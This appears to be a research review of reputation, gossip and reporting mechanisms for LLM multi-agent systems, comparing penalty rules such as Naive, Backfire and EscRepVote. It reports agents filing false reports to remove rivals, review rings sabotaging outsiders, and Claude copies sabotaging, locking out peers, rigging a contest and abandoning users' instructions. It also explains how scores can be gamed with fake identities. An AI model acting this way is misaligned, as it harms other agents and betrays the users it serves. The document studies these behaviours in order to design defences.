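The designer of a reputation system has to decide who writes the record, who can read it, how each event changes an agent's score, and what restrictions a low score brings. The record might be an unalterable ledger of completed tasks or a collection of signed statements about particular skills. Agents can also keep their own notes and pass them on.

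### Reputation and gossip among 20 agents

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built RepuNet, a system that uses such notes. After each encounter, an agent writes a short description of its partner with a score from −1 to 1, and revises both after later encounters. The agent also assesses its own reputation. If the partner's behaviour pleased or displeased it, the agent can gossip to another agent, which then updates its own notes. Agents cut ties with those that have low scores.

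Twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini, some selfish and some public-spirited, took part in three scenarios: a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary programme to save energy, and a game in which one agent invests money with another. The table shows the cooperation rate in the last five rounds.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
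| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Reputation made a large difference, but gossip added only two to four points. So most of the effect came from first-hand experience, as one might expect among 20 agents that keep meeting. RepuNet is therefore better evidence for the value of a track record than for the value of a reputation among strangers. Asking each agent to assess its own reputation may also have encouraged it to behave well, whatever the others thought of it, and the four conditions don't separate these effects.

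In the energy-saving scenario, about 90% of the gossip was positive, which Ren and colleagues contrast with human gossip. The agents may have gossiped positively partly because they had little to complain about, since about 85% of them were taking part by the end. A monitor that relied on such gossip would still learn more about which agents were reliable than about which were not. If it heard nothing about an agent, the agent might be new, isolated or badly behaved. To detect bad conduct, a system probably has to ask for a report after each encounter or reward agents for reporting problems. But agents may have a reason to lie when a negative report harms its target.

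### Reports that remove a rival

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested what happens when agents can report their competitors and a report can remove the target for good. They used three simulated environments:

- In social media marketing, 16 to 64 agents each advertise a product, and 64 simulated users vote for their favourite post. The rules ban deceptive claims, among other things.
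- In the chatbot competition, pairs of agents answer the same request, and simulated users choose the better answer. The rules ban harmful and inaccurate answers.
- In the fishery, 4 to 20 agents share a lake that starts with 3,000 fish. Each can take up to 100 per round, and if the stock falls too low, the fishery collapses and nobody earns anything more. The rules require sustainable fishing and honest reporting of catches.

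Each run lasted up to 15 rounds, and half of the agents were misaligned, meaning prone to act against their developers' intentions. In the main tests, Ye and Steinhardt produced the bad agents by training a Qwen model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. They trained the good agents on good advice and secure code. In other tests, they instead told the bad agents to win at all costs, and sometimes also hinted or said outright that they should misuse the reports. Every agent received the rules and could report violations. A removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the run.

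Under the simplest mechanism, Naive, any report removed its target immediately. In the marketing and chatbot environments, the bad agents filed a much larger share of false reports than the good ones, and good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. Only the bad agents wrote in their reasoning about using reports to eliminate competitors, which nobody had trained or told them to do. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved much the same way.

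In the fishery, the trained bad agents' reports were mostly accurate, and Naive removed bad agents faster than good ones. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this is because the agents that take too many fish do the most damage to everyone else, so even a selfish agent has a reason to report them. A marketing agent, by contrast, benefits if any rival is removed, honest or not.

Agents in the fishery also had better evidence, because they could see how much every other agent had caught, while marketing agents saw only the most popular posts. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of better evidence from the effect of different incentives. Even with the fishery's better evidence, bad agents told to win at all costs filed so many false reports that most agents were gone within three rounds.

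A report counted as false if an AI judge had not flagged its target for a violation. The judge agreed with a more expensive judge on 81% to 89% of agents, and it missed violations more often than it flagged ones that hadn't happened, so some of the "false" reports were probably right. In the chatbot environment, agents were instructed in a single sentence to think about improving their position and reporting their last opponent. This may have encouraged reports against rivals, although good and bad agents received the same instruction.

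*When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) provides separate evidence that language models misuse power over rivals. Agents reviewed one another's scientific papers, and some belonged to rings of five allies. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, ring members sabotaged outsiders' papers in 75% to 80% of the cases where they could, compared with 12% to 20% for other reviewers. With Qwen3.7-Flash, the rates were 30% to 32% for ring members and 11% to 13% for other reviewers. The instructions offered sabotage as an option, so these figures don't show whether the models would have thought of it themselves.

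### Five ways to handle a report

Naive fails because a report alone is enough to remove an agent. Ye and Steinhardt tried four alternatives. In the first, called Checked, a very small language model reads the reporter's reason and the target's last three rounds of actions, and removes the target only if it finds a clear violation. This protects many good agents. However, every report requires a check, and an agent whose report is rejected can file another in the next round without penalty.

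Backfire adds a penalty by removing any agent whose report the check rejects. This works well against agents that constantly file false reports, because it soon removes them. But it also removes a good agent that makes one honest mistake or files a correct report that the small model wrongly rejects.

RepVote keeps a reliability score for each reporter instead. If v is the number of its reports that a check has upheld and f the number that a check has rejected, then

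reliability = (2 + v)/(3 + v + f).

A new agent starts with a reliability of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reliability to the target's suspicion score, and the mechanism checks the target only when that score reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is therefore enough to trigger a check, but one from an agent with a poor record is not. If the check finds a violation, the mechanism removes the target. Either way, it updates the reliability of every agent that contributed a report and resets the suspicion score to zero.

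The weakness of RepVote is that a bad agent can pay for false reports with true ones. As long as it files at least two valid reports before each false one, its score never falls below 2/3. EscRepVote prevents this by making each false report more costly than the last. The first counts as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9 and so on:

reliability = (2 + v)/(3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f)).

The table follows one agent through six reports under both rules.

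| Latest report | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |
| Valid | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| False | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 |
| Valid | 4/6 ≈ 0.67 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| Valid | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 | 5/9 ≈ 0.56 |
| False | 5/8 ≈ 0.63 | 5/15 ≈ 0.33 |
| Valid | 6/9 ≈ 0.67 | 6/16 ≈ 0.38 |

Under RepVote, an agent needs four valid reports to make up for two false ones. Under EscRepVote, it needs 18 valid reports to make up for two false ones and 36 to make up for three. If an agent filed 300 reports and kept its score from ever falling below 2/3, 100 of them could be false under RepVote, but only 9 under EscRepVote.

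A low score makes false reports less effective but doesn't prevent them. Two agents with scores of 1/3 can still start a check if they report the same target. EscRepVote also never removes an agent for filing false reports, so the agent stays until someone reports it for breaking another rule.

The escalating penalty could eventually silence honest reporters too. Suppose a careful agent is wrong in one report out of 20. After 100 reports (95 valid, 5 false), its score is 97/143, or about 0.68. After 200 (190 valid, 10 false), its score falls to 192/358, or about 0.54, although the agent is as reliable as before. Ye and Steinhardt's runs were probably too short for this to matter much. A system that ran for months would need to stop counting old mistakes after a while.

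### Which agents the mechanisms removed

Ye and Steinhardt's best mechanism had removed half as large a share of rule-abiding agents (the false-positive rate) as Naive had when both had removed the same share of rule-breaking ones (the true-positive rate). For example, if Naive had removed 40% of the rule-abiding agents at that point, the best mechanism would have removed 20%.

To compare mechanisms over a whole run, they plotted true positives against false positives and divided the area under the curve by the area that random removal would give. A score of 1 is no better than chance, and a score of 2 means the mechanism removed, on average, twice the share of offenders that random removal would. The last two columns of the table cover all 12 combinations of the three environments and four types of bad agent.

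| | Marketing, trained bad agents | Chatbots, trained bad agents | Fishery, trained bad agents | Lowest score | Settings where it was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 | 2 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 | 5 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 | 1 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 | 4 |

Backfire ranked first in more settings than any other mechanism, mostly those where the instructions encouraged bad agents to misuse reports. It also had the lowest score, 0.72, which is worse than removing agents at random. In the marketing environment, when agents were told to win at all costs, Backfire removed as many offenders as EscRepVote by the end of the run but about twice as many rule-abiding agents. EscRepVote ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, so it is the safest choice for a designer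 who doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect.

Small differences in the table mean little, because EscRepVote's score in the first column changed from 2.76 to 3.40 when Ye and Steinhardt repeated the test with half as many runs. The scores also reflect accuracy more than speed, and in some settings EscRepVote was slower to remove offenders than some of the others. It needed less checking than Checked in 8 of the 12 settings, which matters because monitoring takes resources.

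Every mechanism in the study used the same drastic penalty. Ye and Steinhardt propose several changes that they did not test: using temporary suspensions, limiting how often an agent can act, requiring agents to review a randomly chosen peer every few rounds, and giving less weight to a report against a direct rival.

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) tested milder penalties on small learning agents rather than language models. Its system traces a harmful pattern to the agents most responsible for it, then adjusts their rewards or part of their behaviour. Compared with the same agents running without it, the system reduced rule-breaking interactions in 96% of 324 simulated conditions, typically by about 12%, and barely changed the group's overall performance. Alqithami also proves that if the average cost of intervening exceeds an attacker's gain, the long-run share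 of compromised interactions stays below 100%, which is a weak guarantee because 99% would satisfy it.

### When agents can stop one another directly

Reports at least pass through a mechanism that can check them, but Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents could act against one another without any check. Three copies of the same Claude model each had four hours to translate one piece of software into a different programming language. All three had access to the same machine, and none knew about the others at first.

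With every model tested, the agents soon concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to protect their own work and sabotage that of the others, and in many runs one agent ended the conflict by shutting the others out. In other runs, the agents realised that their rivals had conflicting instructions rather than hostile aims. They then repaired the damage, agreed on a truce and asked for a human to step in.

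Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or without a settlement. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, but in some runs the agents locked the others out before agreeing to one. Anthropic warns that models that are better at carrying out tasks can also take forceful action more quickly.

A truce between agents did not always serve their users. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to decide which language to use. In one, an agent looked for criteria that seemed neutral but favoured its own side. The losers then accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

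None of the three agents had done anything wrong at the start, since each was following a legitimate instruction. An agent that sees a peer undoing its work can't easily tell whether the peer is misbehaving or has different orders, and having its own task to finish gives it a reason to assume the peer is misbehaving. If it can halt the peer, the outcome depends on which agent acts first rather than on whose instructions should take priority.

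To limit this danger, a developer should let workers shut one another out only if their role requires it. An agent with a stake in a dispute should be able to request a halt, but a monitor or person without a stake should decide. If waiting would be too dangerous, the agent could impose a short pause that ends automatically unless someone else confirms it. The developer should also record who ordered each halt and why, so that the halted agent's owner can challenge it. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) makes a related theoretical proposal to set out in advance who may act and how evidence is recorded and reviewed. Anthropic's experiment shows why such limits are needed but didn't test them.

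### Authority that depends on reputation

A reputation score can also determine in advance how much an agent is allowed to do, which Tomašev and colleagues call graduated authority. An agent with a poor or short record works under strict limits, such as a maximum value for each transaction and compulsory oversight, while an agent with a good record works with little intervention. For high-stakes work, even an agent with a good record would receive permission for only one task at a time, with human approval where appropriate.

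In the payment example, a new payments agent might send up to £100 without a check. After 360 checked transfers without a duplicate, the company could raise the limit to £500. A new monitor could likewise start with the power to pause a payment for an hour, and gain the power to cancel one only after its alarms had proved accurate.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose an automatic cut-off. If an agent's score drops suddenly, the system immediately withdraws its permissions and any it has passed on to other agents. This would limit the damage from an agent that goes wrong, but also make false reports more powerful. They also warn of clients that give an agent valid work and then falsely report failure to drive it out of the market. With an automatic cut-off, a few such reports could halt a competitor, much as a single report did under Naive.

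To handle disputes, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the worker put down a deposit before starting a task. A client that challenges the result must match the deposit, so a false complaint puts the client's money at risk. A panel of human experts or AI agents decides any dispute that automatic checks can't settle. The paper is a design framework with no experiments, so there is no evidence yet that the graduated limits or their safeguards work.

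### Building a score on easy tasks

Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. One remedy is to score each kind of work separately. *AgentReputation* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) proposes a reputation card for each field and type of task, but this framework is also untested. Each separate score also rests on less evidence, because an agent may have done only a few tasks of any one kind.

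It is therefore tempting to borrow evidence from related skills. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, show how an attacker can exploit this. Their estimate of an agent's ability at one skill is a weighted average of its results, in which direct results have a weight of 1 and results from a related skill have a smaller weight, β. Suppose an attacker has succeeded once at an easy related skill and has never tried the skill that matters. Its estimate is

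(β × 1 × 1)/(β × 1) = 1.

The weight cancels out, so the attacker gets a perfect score however little the system borrows. An honest specialist that has succeeded in 45 of 50 direct attempts scores about 0.9 and loses the work to the attacker. In one of Xia and Wang's tests, this attack raised the average gap in ability between the best agent and the chosen one from 0 to 0.94, on a scale from 0 to 1.

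Xia and Wang tested a remedy: borrow nothing for an agent that has no direct results. This limits the attack but doesn't end it, because the attacker can still spend the resources needed to get some direct results. Borrowing also helped only when agents had very different strengths, there was little direct evidence, and ability at one skill predicted ability at another.

### New identities and fake customers

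Reputation deters misconduct only if an agent can't easily leave its record behind. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, modelled when an agent would do better to cheat its clients and start again under a new name. Roughly, it stays honest if

value of its reputation + cost of starting again + deposit lost ≥ gain from cheating.

The value of an agent's reputation here means the extra future business it brings compared with a fresh start. Suppose this is worth £5,000, a new identity costs £10, and the agent is holding £8,000 of its clients' money. Without a deposit, the agent gains by cheating, because it takes £8,000 and loses only £5,010. If it would also lose a £3,000 deposit, its total loss would be £8,010, so it stays honest. A better reputation gives the agent more to lose but also attracts more money for it to take. Deposits also make honest work more expensive.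 Gatta and colleagues tested the idea only with equations and numerical examples.

When identities are easy to create, one agent can also pose as many satisfied customers. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found this happening on a large scale in ERC-8004, a public registry where agents on three blockchains can collect ratings. Their study covers more than 170,000 registered agents and runs to May 2026.

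| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers that appeared to be coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid reviews once these were removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical cost of creating or destroying a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The registry stops owners from rating their own agents directly, but an owner can open another account and rate the agent from there. At these prices, an agent could ruin a competitor's score for less than the cost of an honest sale.

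*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tying every agent to a human or organisation, so that others can see when several agents have the same owner, but it doesn't report a test of this. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, propose a remedy that doesn't require anyone to prove their identity. It rates a provider using payments from customers who share a supplier with the buyer. Suppose a company is considering a new printing firm and already buys from a paper merchant. If another of the merchant's customers also pays the printing firm, the firm gets a rating. A fraudster can invent thousands of customers, but they don't affect the rating until they spend real money at a supplier the company already uses.

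Ramji and colleagues tested this on 66 million real payments by agents, with simulated attackers. An attacker had to spend the equivalent of about 20% of the targeted buyers' total spending to manipulate the ratings, compared with 0.9% under an ordinary method based on similar customers. The best version also correctly predicted the next new provider for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% when providers were ranked by number of customers. The protection fails if the attacker controls a supplier that the buyer already uses.

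Payments also say little about bad conduct. When the company paid twice for its leaflets, it would have looked like an especially satisfied customer.

An agent can also keep its name while everything else about it changes. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that established reputation methods assume stable identities and don't directly deal with an agent whose code someone has replaced. A company could treat a new model under an old name as a partial newcomer and lower its limits until it has built up new evidence.

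### Honest newcomers

Measures against new identities tend to harm honest newcomers too. If anyone can escape a bad record by taking a new name without penalty, others have to distrust every new name and make newcomers "pay their dues", as *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) puts it. Anduin leaves a new provider unrated until a customer with a connection to the buyer has paid it, so a good new provider, such as a printer, might wait a long time for a rating.

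*Internet 3.0* (2025) proposes a ranking rule that gives every agent a small starting weight and proves that no newcomer's score can fall to zero. A newcomer with a positive score could still rank too low for anyone to choose it.

A generous starting score, by contrast, could let an agent escape a bad record by rejoining under another name. EscRepVote starts every agent at 2/3, and one false report lowers a new agent's score to 1/3. If the agent could rejoin under another name, its score would immediately return to 2/3. Ye and Steinhardt's agents couldn't rejoin, so the results don't show how well the mechanism would work if they could.

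Graduated authority is a possible compromise, though none of these studies tested it for this purpose. Newcomers could start with small jobs and frequent checks, which would let honest ones build a record and leave dishonest ones little to steal. For example, the company could order 100 leaflets from the new printer and pay when they arrive.
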